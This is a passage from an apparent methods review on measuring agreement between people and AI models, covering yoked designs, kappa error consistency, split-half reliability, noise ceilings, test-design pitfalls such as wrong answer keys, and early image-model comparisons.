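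Yoking reproduces what an observer sees but not an interaction. The original partners were right 88% of the time and the yoked viewers 75%. A partner could answer before the drawing was finished or wait for more detail, and the sketcher could adapt to their mistakes, while yoked viewers saw only finished drawings.

### Yoked people and vision–language models

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few evaluations of AI models that use the word "yoked". It used transcripts of games in which one player described an abstract shape, called a tangram, and others had to find it among 12. Over the six rounds of each game, long descriptions turned into short nicknames. The yoked and shuffled human data came from an earlier study by the same group, *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025).

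The 99 people in the yoked condition each read one of ten games in its original order, so about ten people saw each sequence. Another 97 read a game in shuffled order, and 89 read one backwards. Shuffling here isolates the effect of order better than it did in the drawing game, because all the descriptions still came from the same game. Both people and models did worse on games in shuffled order than in the original order. Models did better on backward games than on shuffled ones, but people did not.

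Tan and colleagues could compare participants with each other only in the yoked and backward conditions, where several participants had seen the same trials in the same order. When they split the participants into two halves, the halves' item accuracies correlated at 0.42 in the yoked condition and 0.48 in the backward condition. The correlations between the four models and the human item accuracies ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 in the yoked condition and from 0.23 to 0.40 in the backward condition.

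The models were not fully yoked to the people, however, because their context included the correct answer to every earlier trial, whereas people learned only whether their own choice was right. This probably affected which later trials were hard. After getting a shape wrong in one round, people got it right in the next only about half the time, while most of the models recovered from their mistakes in the yoked and shuffled conditions. The difference in feedback may therefore explain some of the gap between models and people.

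The correlations also aren't comparable across conditions. Between models and people, they were higher with shuffled games (0.28 to 0.38) than with yoked ones, and higher still (0.55 to 0.61) when the trials came from different games in random order. But in the shuffled and random-order conditions, Tan and colleagues first averaged the results for each description over many different sequences. This removes some of the variation due to context, so the higher values don't show that models resemble people more when the order is scrambled.

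Other studies use similar designs under different names. A mental rotation study uses the term "trial coupling". Vision researchers write of "between-subject agreement" or say that all observers saw the same stimuli, which does not always mean in the same order. The term "human-human agreement" can be confusing, because in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* it means one person's agreement with themselves when the second half of a block repeats the first in a new order.

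### Agreement that comes from the order

Seeing the items in the same order can also make two people agree for reasons unrelated to the items. Suppose that all 200 items in a test are equally hard, but people tire and their accuracy drops from 90% in the first half to 70% in the second. The formula for identical observers still applies, but the probability now depends on the position of the trial. The variance of this probability is 0.01, so two people who share an order will have a correlation of 0.01/0.16 = 0.06. If accuracy drops from 100% to 60%, the correlation is 0.25, as with the easy and hard items. If each person gets the items in a separate random order, the expected correlation is 0 in both cases.

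A model that does not tire would have an expected correlation of 0 with either person. It would seem to find different items hard from the people, although all the items are equally hard. Learning, feedback and the influence of the previous item can produce similar effects.

If everyone sees the items in the same order, no analysis can fully separate the effect of an item from the effect of its position. Using several orders, with at least two people on each, solves this problem. Researchers can then compare agreement between people who shared an order with agreement between people who saw the same items in different orders, and the difference is due to the sequence. Whether to remove that difference depends on the task. In the tangram games, learning from earlier descriptions is part of the skill being tested, but in an object recognition test, fatigue is just a nuisance.

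A shared bias can also inflate agreement, as in the previous section's example of cats and dogs. Kim and Burge (2018), in *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, asked three people to judge which way surfaces sloped in 3,600 small patches of natural scenes. The people and a model both chose certain directions too often, so Kim and Burge subtracted each observer's average error for each true direction. The remaining errors were still correlated, so the people and the model also responded alike to differences between patches that sloped the same way.

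### Where people look first

In *There's Waldo!*, Miconi, Groomes and Kreiman (2014) measured agreement within a person, between people, and between people and a model on the same items. They showed 16 people a target object and then a circle of six objects, and tracked which object each person looked at first. Pairs of participants had the same targets and the same sets of objects, and most participants repeated their trials in a second session. The order of the trials and the positions of the objects were random each time, so neither fatigue nor a habit of looking at, say, the top of the screen could create agreement.

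Two people who are good at finding the target will often look at the same object just because both found the target. Miconi and colleagues calculated this chance agreement with the formula CAPA uses (see the previous section), treating the six objects as the answer options. When the target was present, people looked at it first 65% of the time, so chance agreement was about 45%, far above the one in six expected if people looked at random.

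People agreed with themselves more than chance, and with each other slightly less than with themselves. The model, which directs attention to places that share features with the target, agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, but still more than chance. Even on trials without a target, where there was no right answer to find, its agreement was above chance for 15 of the 16 people. The evidence was weaker on trials where both the model and the person first looked at a wrong object, because agreement was above chance for only 7 people.

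When the same six objects appeared twice without the target, first looks often fell on the same object if people were searching for the same target both times. If the targets were different, agreement was barely above the one in six expected by chance. First looks therefore depended much more on what people were searching for than on whether an object stood out.

Miconi and colleagues argue that between-person agreement sets a limit for models, since it is unrealistic to expect a model to predict people better than other people do. This is a sensible benchmark but not a strict limit, because a second person's responses add noise that a noise-free model would not.

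### When people agree too little

In some tasks, people agree so little on single trials that a model has hardly anything to predict. For example, in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, participants in virtual reality saw two shapes made of cubes and decided whether they were the same shape or mirror images. In one version, they could turn one of the shapes with a thumbstick. Each participant shared one session of trials with the previous participant and another with the next, which gave two cohorts with one response each to the same series of trials.

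Across 550 trials, error consistency was 0.163 between the two cohorts, compared with the 0.01 and 0.08 reported earlier between the model and each cohort. Together with the accuracies, these values imply that one cohort made 21 errors and the other 29, with 5 in common, where chance would produce about 1. By the same calculation, the model made 21 errors and shared 1 with the first cohort and 3 with the second. The difference between "weak agreement" among people and almost none with the model is therefore only two to four shared errors, and one more or one fewer would change kappa by roughly 0.04.

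Reaction times contain more information than a few errors, but they were not very consistent either. On trials where people correctly recognized two shapes as the same, the correlation between the cohorts' reaction times was 0.52 when the shapes had the same orientation, and 0.27, 0.23 and 0.36 when they differed by 60, 120 and 180 degrees. Some of the scatter may arise only because some people are slower than others on every trial. The number of times people turned a shape also differed between the cohorts. The researchers gave up on modelling single trials and compared their model with average behaviour instead.

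The weak agreement could mean that each person's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, or that different people reliably find different pairs of shapes hard. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated trials rather than one response per person. Six participants accidentally received the same session twice in the version without the thumbstick, so comparing their two attempts could give a first estimate of how much each person's behaviour varies.

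## How does split-half reliability set a ceiling for a model?

When single responses agree as weakly as they did in the mental rotation study, researchers can average over people to reduce the noise. Some noise remains because every study has a limited number of participants, and a model can't predict it. To judge a model's correlation with human item accuracies, we first need the reliability of those accuracies, which is the share of the variance between items that doesn't come from noise. *Spelling performance on the web and in the lab* explains this kind of reliability as the correlation to expect with the item accuracies of a second group of the same size. Its dictation test had 100 participants, so the second group would be another 100 people tested under the same conditions.

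### Splitting the participants in half

Few studies recruit a second group, so researchers divide the one they have:

1. Split the participants at random into two equal halves.
2. Compute the accuracy on each item separately in each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of item accuracies across items.
4. Repeat this for many random splits and average the correlations.
5. Correct the average, r, to the full number of participants with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r).

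The correction is needed because each half contains only half the people, so its item accuracies are noisier than the whole group's. Suppose 20 people take the test of 100 easy and 100 hard items from the previous sections, and everyone has the same chance of getting a given item right. The item accuracies of two groups of 10 will correlate at about 0.77, so the corrected reliability for all 20 people is 2 × 0.77 / 1.77 = 0.87.

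The general formula starts from the correlation r between two single people and gives the reliability for k people:

reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the example r is 0.25, so for 20 people the reliability is 5 / 5.75 = 0.87 again. The variances give the same result. The item probabilities have a variance of 0.04, however many people take the test. Luck adds 0.12 to the variance of one person's responses but only 0.12 / 20 = 0.006 to the variance of the average of 20 people, so the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.006) = 0.87.

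The formula also gives the number of people a study needs. In the example, reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes 27 people, and reaching 0.95 takes 57. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected human judgments about meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context. The formula can also give the reliability of a single response. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), the ratings of two half-groups correlated at 0.356 over 2,000 random splits, which implies a reliability of 0.525 for the full group and 0.138 for a single rating.

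Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910, as *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* recounts. They wanted to know how reliably a mental test ranks people and how much more reliable it would become with more questions. Here, the study ranks items instead of people, and adding people rather than questions makes the ranking more reliable. Stable differences between people count as noise, because a new group would consist of different people.

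Running thousands of splits removes the effect of how any one split happened to divide the data, but it doesn't make up for having few participants or items. The spread of the results across splits is therefore not a confidence interval. Researchers can also estimate the variances directly, without splitting, using a statistic known as the intraclass correlation. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tried both methods on the same ratings and got results within 0.007 of each other.

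If everyone sees the items in the same order, both methods also mistake the agreement due to that order for reliability.

### From reliability to a ceiling

Noise lowers a correlation by an amount we can calculate. Let X be the observed item accuracies of a group of people, and let Y be those of a model. Each is the sum of true values (T for the people, U for the model) and noise. If the noise in each is unrelated to the true values and to the noise in the other, the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of T and U.

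Noise does increase the spread of both sets of numbers, however. The reliability of X is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so the standard deviation of X is that of T divided by the square root of the reliability. The same goes for Y and U. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

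The best possible model has a true correlation of 1 with people and a reliability of 1, because it has no noise of its own. Its observed correlation is the square root of the human reliability, which is called the noise ceiling. For the 20 people in the example, the ceiling is √0.87 = 0.93. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves that no model can have a higher expected correlation. It also proves that a model reaches the ceiling if its predictions are an increasing linear function of the true item accuracies, so a model that scores 30 points below people on every item can still reach it.

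*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' predictions with the average survey answers of people in different societies. The ceiling is 0.90. Squaring this gives a reliability of 0.81, so about a fifth of the variance between societies in these answers is noise.

The ceiling of 0.93 is higher than the 0.87 that a second group of 20 people would reach, because the second group's data would also contain noise. Likewise, two groups of 10 people correlate at 0.77 in the example, but a noise-free model would correlate with either group at √0.77 = 0.88.

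In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, for example, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict the answers to new questions in a survey of Baltimore residents before anyone had been asked. In one test, the model ranked 21 questions by how much conservatives' and liberals' answers would differ. The actual differences were small, and the rankings from two random halves of the respondents correlated at only 0.35. The ranking from a version of the model fine-tuned on answers from 2024 correlated with the ranking from a half-sample at 0.47.

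According to the formula, a noise-free prediction would correlate at √0.35 = 0.59 with half the respondents and 0.72 with all of them, so the model was still below the ceiling. The exact figures are unreliable because the formulas are only approximate for rank correlations and the correlation between halves was between 0.05 and 0.60 in 95% of the splits.

### The model's own noise

A language model whose answers vary between runs also has a reliability below 1. Suppose such a model has the same chance as people of getting each item in the example right, and we run it once. Its single answers have a reliability of 0.25, like one person's, so its expected correlation with the 20 people's item accuracies is √(0.25 × 0.87) = 0.47. That is only about half the ceiling of 0.93, even though the model's chances of success match people's perfectly. Averaging five runs per item would raise the expected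 correlation to 0.74, and averaging 20 would raise it to 0.87.

Researchers can measure this reliability by splitting a model's runs in half, just as they split participants. *The Illusion of Robustness* did this to check its finding that irrelevant text affects different questions in different models. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the estimated changes in accuracy had a reliability of at least 0.75 for all eight models. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise alone can't explain the near-zero correlations the paper found.

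For image classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image, researchers can instead train new copies from different random starting points, which can change the answers. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten copies of each of six networks to predict how authentic AI-generated images look to people. The ratings came from 25 participants and had a split-half correlation of 0.50, which makes their reliability 0.67 and the ceiling for a noise-free model 0.82. The average correlation between the predictions of two copies of the same network ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across the six networks. This lowers the ceiling for a single copy to 0.74–0.78, depending on the network.

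A reliable model can still match people poorly. The network ResNet152 was among the most reliable, at 0.91, but its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.51, one of the lowest.

Differences between copies of a network count as noise if the claim is about that type of network. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, point out that the quirks of a single copy lower a model's score, and suggest treating several copies like several people. For a claim about how well one particular trained network predicts people, the right ceiling is 0.82, because that network's answers are fixed.

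The wording of a prompt can change a language model's answer even when the model chooses answers without randomness. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) tested 15 language models with different instructions and different orders of the answer options. A single combination of instructions and option order measured item difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65. Using a single prompt to estimate how difficult items are for a model in general would therefore limit the correlation with human difficulty to about √0.65 = 0.81, even if the human data had no noise.

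### Predicting one person at a time

Some studies compare a model with each participant separately and average the results, which calls for a lower ceiling. Golan and colleagues did this with 30 people who judged which digits they could see in 820 images, most of them designed to make two models disagree. They estimated the ceiling in two ways. For the lower estimate, they correlated each participant's responses with the average of the others' responses, then averaged the correlations. The upper estimate is the highest mean correlation that any single set of predictions could achieve with these participants.

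In the example with 20 people, a noise-free model would correlate with one person's responses at √0.25 = 0.50. Leaving one person out and correlating their responses with the average of the other 19 gives √(0.25 × 0.86) = 0.46, which is a little too low because that average is still noisy. The best set of predictions for these 20 people is their own average, which correlates with each of them at 0.54. This is too high because the average includes each person's own noise.

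These estimates apply to a model that makes the same predictions for everyone. If people reliably differ, a model fitted to each person could do better. In the experiment with edge images from the previous section, two people's responses correlated at 0.33, and a person's first and second responses at 0.55. The ceiling for predicting single responses would therefore be √0.33 = 0.57 for one model of everybody, and √0.55 = 0.74 for a model that accounted for which images each person finds hard. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* for brain recordings, where researchers usually do fit a model to each person. For such models, leaving one person out gives only a lower bound on the ceiling, however many participants there are.

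The right baseline depends on the question:

| Question | Baseline | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How well could any model predict the item accuracies of these 20 people? | Square root of the reliability | 0.93 |
| How well would another 20 people predict them? | Reliability | 0.87 |
| How well could one model predict each person's responses? | Between the two estimates of Golan and colleagues | 0.46 to 0.54 |
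| How well do one person's responses predict another's? | Correlation between two people, yoked if order matters | 0.25 |

The leave-one-out value of 0.46 is also a fair human baseline for the correlation between one run of a model and the average of a group, because the model, like the person left out, answers each item once.

### Common mistakes

Suppose a noise-free model has a true correlation of 0.60 with people. Its observed correlation with the 20 people in the example is 0.60 × 0.93 = 0.56, and dividing by 0.93 recovers the true value. Two mistakes would overstate this correlation. Forgetting the Spearman–Brown correction and dividing by √0.77 gives 0.64, as does dividing by the reliability, 0.87, instead of its square root. Making both mistakes, and so dividing by 0.77, gives 0.73.

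Researchers often treat split-half reliability as the highest possible correlation, as van Bree and colleagues showed in a 2025 analysis cited by Maier and colleagues. It is actually the highest possible share of variance explained, so the highest possible correlation is its square root. Bafna and colleagues give the correct formula in an appendix, but their main text labels the correlation between halves as the ceiling. For the difference between conservatives and liberals, this puts the "ceiling" at 0.35, below the fine-tuned model's correlation of 0.56 with the full sample.

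Using the reliability as the ceiling instead of its square root is a mistake, but it hardly matters when the data are very reliable. *From sound to source* (Alavilli and McDermott, 2026) measured how well people recognise different categories of sound, and the results from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.97. The paper used the corrected reliability of 0.99 as the ceiling, and the square root of that also rounds to 0.99.

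The Spearman–Brown correction would be a mistake if the model's correlation also came from half-samples. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) split 20 people into groups of 10 and six trained copies of each model into groups of three, then correlated the human groups with the model groups, so the uncorrected half-sample reliability is the right one to use. But their paper, *Pixels over Symbols*, shows the correlation between the human halves, 0.787, as the ceiling, when a noise-free model could reach √0.787 = 0.89. One of the models had a correlation of 0.452, which is 57% of 0.787 but only 51% of 0.89. The 57% is still meaningful because it compares the model with another ten people.

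Mixing single-response and group baselines can cause larger errors, in either direction. The perfect model, answering once per item, correlates with the 20 people at 0.47, which looks poor against a ceiling of 0.93. A noise-free model with a true correlation of only 0.60 would correlate with individual people at 0.30, which looks better than human because people correlate with each other at 0.25.

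The last mistake is to correct a correlation using poorly estimated reliabilities. If two measurements both have a reliability of 0.10 and correlate at 0.05, the corrected correlation is 0.50. But if both reliabilities happen to be estimated at 0.01 in a small sample, the result is 5, which is impossible for a correlation. Li and Ni had this problem when they correlated two scores for how hard pictures are for image classifiers, using two trained copies and about 500 pictures in each of 100 categories. The usual correction gave values above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the categories, and the largest was around 24,000.

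Smaller errors in reliability estimates are harder to notice. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its reliability estimates for short questionnaires were too low, which inflated the corrected correlations between people's answers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that correcting for low reliabilities also makes the result more uncertain.

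Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, so that the correction is more likely to be too small than too large. They tested the rule in simulations with true reliabilities of 0.2. With 50 items, it made no correction in 87% of cases and did no better than the uncorrected correlation. With 500 items, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

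When researchers know only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected correlation to that correlation divided by the bound, capped at 1. If the model in the example had a correlation of 0.30 with individual people, the range would run from 0.30 to 0.65 (0.30 divided by the leave-one-out value of 0.46), which includes the true value of 0.60.

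## When is a weak correlation produced by the measurement?

Correcting for noise, as in the previous section, can't fix a badly designed test. A test may be too short, too easy or too uniform to show real agreement, or the people and the model may in effect have taken different tests. Some of these faults can also produce spurious agreement.

### Too few trials

In the 200-item test on which the person and the model both scored 80%, kappa was 0.25. Another 200 items of the same kind would give a somewhat different value. The standard formula for large samples gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.41, which is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. With 1,000 items, the interval would be 0.18 to 0.32.

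For two unrelated observers of equal accuracy, kappa scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of items. With 160 silhouettes this is 0.08, so a kappa of 0.15 or −0.15 could be due to chance. Geirhos and colleagues found their chance band by simulating 100,000 experiments with unrelated observers, because the confidence interval Cohen published with kappa had turned out to be wrong. Many studies still used that interval.

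Telling two models apart takes far more data. If their kappas with a person are 0.25 and 0.30, and the two estimates are independent, it takes about 4,000 items for the difference to be statistically significant. Fewer items are needed if the two models make similar errors, because some of the chance variation then cancels out.

### Confidence intervals for error consistency

Studies had usually reported error consistency without any interval. Klein and colleagues obtain one by bootstrapping, which imitates repeated experiments by resampling the data:

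1. From the N trials, draw N at random with replacement, keeping the two observers' results on each trial together.
2. Compute kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

For experiments not yet run, they simulate the responses with the copy model. If the true kappa is 0.5, the interval is still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A width of 0.2 is roughly as large as the gap between people and machines that such experiments are meant to detect.

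Near those extremes, short tests also give values that are too low on average. If an observer makes 3 errors in 100 trials, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them, which makes kappa 0.

Klein and colleagues then re-analysed model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark in which people and 52 image models classified pictures altered in 17 ways, for example by adding noise or removing colour. Typically four to six people saw each set of 160 to 640 pictures. The benchmark averages kappa over people, then over the strengths of each alteration, then over the 17 alterations. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped this whole calculation 10,000 times.

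People still agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people, so the main result held. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of pairs kept their order (Klein and colleagues give 88%, which is tau itself). The benchmark can therefore separate the top of the table from the bottom, but it can't order models that are close together.

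The ranking of models by how human they look also depends heavily on how the pictures were altered. Rank correlations between pairs of alterations ranged from −0.45 to 0.72, so the models that look most human under one alteration can look least human under another.

Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and behaviour, uses some of the same human data. It does not store the models' individual responses, so Klein and colleagues simulated them, assuming that each model's accuracy was in the middle of the range its kappa allowed. Among the 30 models with the highest kappas, the best was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text. Any of the other nine models in the top ten could have ranked second.

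They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%. They also recommend a human accuracy of 50%, which makes kappa easier to interpret, but 75% is the usual compromise in psychophysics because people lose motivation when they fail too often. Resampling only the trials treats the people tested as fixed. A claim about people in general needs an interval that resamples the people too, and with four to six people that interval will be wide.

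### Few errors and lucky guesses

Suppose two observers each score 97% on 200 items. Each makes 6 errors, and kappa depends entirely on how many of the 6 they share:

| Shared errors | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1 |

In the test at 97% accuracy, one more shared error raises kappa by 0.17. If the true kappa is 0.31, as it was between people on the edge images, about one such test in seven will contain no shared errors. A test at 97% accuracy would need more than 1,300 items to produce 40 errors per observer, the number that the test at 80% accuracy provides.

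When there are few answers to choose from, guessing hides agreement even at moderate accuracy. Let two observers know the answers to exactly the same 60% of items and guess at random on the others:

| Answer options | Accuracy | Expected kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 62.5% | 0.90 |

When two observers know the same items and guess independently on the rest, their expected kappa is K(k − 1) / [1 + K(k − 1)], where K is the share of items they know and k is the number of options. If they know equally many items but not the same ones, the expected kappa is this value times the kappa between the sets of items they know. On a two-option test where each knows about 60% of the items, a kappa of 0.50 for knowledge would therefore appear as 0.19. Near chance accuracy, expected kappa is small even when observers know the same items. If they know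 the same 10% of items on a two-option test, they score 55% on average and have an expected kappa of 0.09.

However, real guesses are rarely random. If both observers prefer the same option when unsure, or are drawn to the same wrong answer, their guesses will raise kappa instead.

### Items that are all about equally hard

A correlation between item accuracies can only be high if the items differ in difficulty. Suppose people get half of the items right 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, while the model's accuracy on each item is 10 points above or below theirs, at random. With enough responses to remove all noise, the two sets of item accuracies correlate at 0.89. If people instead get half of the items right 65% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the model's accuracy on each item is still 10 points above or below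 theirs.

Dividing by a noise ceiling can't correct this, because the example contains no noise. Noise would widen the contrast between the two correlations, to 0.80 and 0.19 if the human accuracies came from only 20 people. Reporting the typical distance between human and model accuracy alongside the correlation helps, because that distance is 10 points in both tests. Cowley and colleagues advise choosing trials that vary as much as possible in difficulty, but screening out those so hard that participants give up.

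Very easy and very hard items have the opposite effect and raise measured agreement. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 variants of one image network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. Kappa between networks was around 0.7, regardless of how their design or training differed. When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which the networks agreed, many of the kappas fell towards zero. They concluded that the very easy and very hard images had masked real differences between the networks.

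The method itself causes part of that fall, because it removes images based on the results of the same networks whose agreement it measures. With only two networks, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements and a kappa of −1, however similar the networks were. The effect is weaker with 13 networks, and Meding and colleagues point out that any two could still agree on the remaining images. A cleaner test would use one set of networks to choose the images and another to measure agreement.

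### Equal averages, unequal conditions

Two observers can have the same overall accuracy but do well in different conditions. For example, a person might identify 95 of 100 line drawings and 65 of 100 silhouettes correctly, while a model identifies 65 of the drawings and 95 of the silhouettes. Both score 80%. If their errors within each condition are unrelated, kappa is −0.14. The highest possible kappa is only 0.06, which occurs when the weaker observer in each condition also makes all 5 of the better observer's errors.

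The low value reflects a real difference in how the observers perform across conditions, but it gives almost no information about which drawings are hard. Computing kappa separately for each condition removes this effect. The limit set by unequal accuracies remains, and here it is 0.18. If both observers were instead better at drawings, pooling the conditions would raise kappa, as it did with the cats and dogs in an earlier section.

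Such gaps in accuracy are common. On the silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and two observers with those scores cannot have a kappa above 0.56. Qian and colleagues found low kappas for edge images where the two accuracies were far apart, and they attribute at least part of the reported gap between people and networks to this difference in accuracy. Klein and colleagues considered dropping conditions with large accuracy gaps from the model-vs-human benchmark but decided against it, because each model would then be tested on different conditions.

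### When people and models take different tests

Unequal test conditions mostly lower agreement, because one side faces difficulties that the other doesn't. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues used, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. A network has no such limit, so a person who blinks and misses a picture may make an error that no network would share. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how much time people had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. It warns that a poorly run human test can set the baseline too low.

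The answer format can cause errors too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, and OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano gave no readable answer to 154 of them. Counting these as wrong would add errors that may have little to do with the pictures. Leaving them out could also skew the results, because they were not a random sample.

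Instructions are easier to equalise. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 published psychology experiments into a common format that generates both a web page for participants and a prompt for models. A researcher checked each conversion against the original until the stimuli, instructions and response options matched, which took about an hour per experiment.

The way researchers select items can by itself produce a gap between people and models. A 2016 study cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Human accuracy dropped by 0.71 between the last recognisable version and the next, while the accuracy of computer vision programs dropped by only 0.14. The study concluded that the programs lacked features essential to human vision. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski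 et al., 2020) repeated the search but used a network's own results to decide where to stop. The network's accuracy then dropped by 0.99. Matching the procedure therefore removed the difference in the size of the drop, but the drop still came at different crops for people and networks.

Other faults make agreement look too high. Networks trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 classes, while the people in these experiments choose among 16 categories. To compare them, Geirhos and colleagues averaged a network's probabilities over all the classes in a category, such as all breeds of dog. Qian and colleagues traced the networks' shared response biases, mentioned earlier, to this rule, which also lowered the networks' accuracy. Replacing it with a classifier fitted to the 16 categories eliminated the unusually high kappas between networks. The original rule probably lowered the networks' agreement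 with people, who don't share the bias.

Using a language model to grade written answers can make agreement look higher or lower than it is. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns that items that are hard for the tested model may also be hard for the grader. The grader may then accept the model's mistakes and reject a person's correct answers, which lowers measured agreement. If it misjudges the same items for everyone, it raises measured agreement.

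### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key usually creates false agreement, because everyone who gives the true answer counts as wrong. Take two observers with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors on 200 items, 20 of which then turn out to have wrong keys:

| Answer keys | Person's score | Model's score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 20 wrong, and neither observer gives the listed answer | 81% | 81% | 0.47 |
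| 20 wrong, and the model always gives the listed answer | 81% | 91% | −0.07 |

The case in the last row can arise when a model's training data contain the same mistakes as the test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that larger image networks reproduced systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones. A person would not reproduce these errors, so they lower the agreement between models and people.

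A label error rate of 10% is realistic. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a new human relabelling of ImageNet's validation images, according to which 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. An older relabelling gives 15.7% and 69%. The two relabellings disagree on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both, wrong labels are much more common among the images that every classifier got wrong.

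This weakens Meding and colleagues' claim that label errors explain little of why some images are misclassified by every network. They had detected the errors with software, which flagged about 6% of the images. Guo tested a rule that keeps only images that four particular models misclassify. The rule kept 10.8% of the images, close to the share of "impossible" images in Meding and colleagues' study, and 41% of the kept images had wrong labels.

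Wrong answer keys do much less harm to comparisons of average accuracy. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how much time and memory programs need, points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model. It therefore hardly changes the difference between two models' scores. But scoring every model against the same wrong label also inflates kappa.

Language benchmarks have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many bad keys to automatic methods of building tests, and others to mistakes copied from older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some questions have no single best answer. When models all choose the same option and it differs from the key, that is a useful sign that the key may be wrong, but not proof. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, this happened on 8.9% of the questions, counting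 only readable answers. Yet when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when their answers were paired at random. People therefore have to check such questions before anyone corrects the key.

### When noise is not the explanation

Measurement can weaken a correlation in many ways, but most of these explanations can be tested. Suppose a model and a person, both at 80% accuracy, have a kappa of 0.05, while two people have a kappa of 0.31. With 160 items, the confidence intervals are −0.11 to 0.21 for the model and person and 0.13 to 0.49 for the two people, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 items, the intervals narrow to −0.02 to 0.12 and 0.24 to 0.38, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

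Correcting for noise does not make a very low correlation high either, provided the human data are reasonably reliable. On the edge images, the ceiling for predicting individual responses with a single model for all participants was 0.57. A noise-free model that correlated with individual people at 0.10 would have a corrected correlation of only 0.17. If a correlation stays low after correction, has a narrow interval and comes from a fairly matched test, it can be attributed to the model rather than the measurement.

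Wu and colleagues checked several of these explanations using R², the squared correlation between average human and model responses. Most of the responses were judgments with no right answer, so the results concern noise in general rather than shared errors. The best of 50 models reached an R² of 0.59 on experiments in text form, while the reference value from split halves of the participants was 0.93. In a check on one of the models, Gemma 4 26B, raising the number of runs from 5 to 50 left R² at 0.48 to 0.49, so unstable model answers do not explain the gap.

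To rule out poor human data and faulty conversion, they also ran the converted versions of 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model did slightly better than the new participants in three experiments, but in two of the video experiments its R² was only 0.21 and 0.15, compared with 0.92 and 0.82 for the new participants.

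## Do image models fail on the same pictures as people?

Image models fail on some of the same pictures as people, but in most studies a model and a person share fewer errors than two people do. Most of the evidence comes from object recognition, where a person and a network can receive the same picture. Findings from before 2025 concern networks that are now old, but later studies still use them as a baseline.

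### The first comparisons, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Rajalingham and colleagues compared people, rhesus macaques and six neural networks on millions of trials. Observers saw a distorted picture of an object for 100 milliseconds and then chose the object from two options, according to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. The networks' behaviour differed significantly from that of people and monkeys. Geirhos and colleagues note that the study compared errors on each image only after averaging over participants, so it did not measure agreement with any one person.

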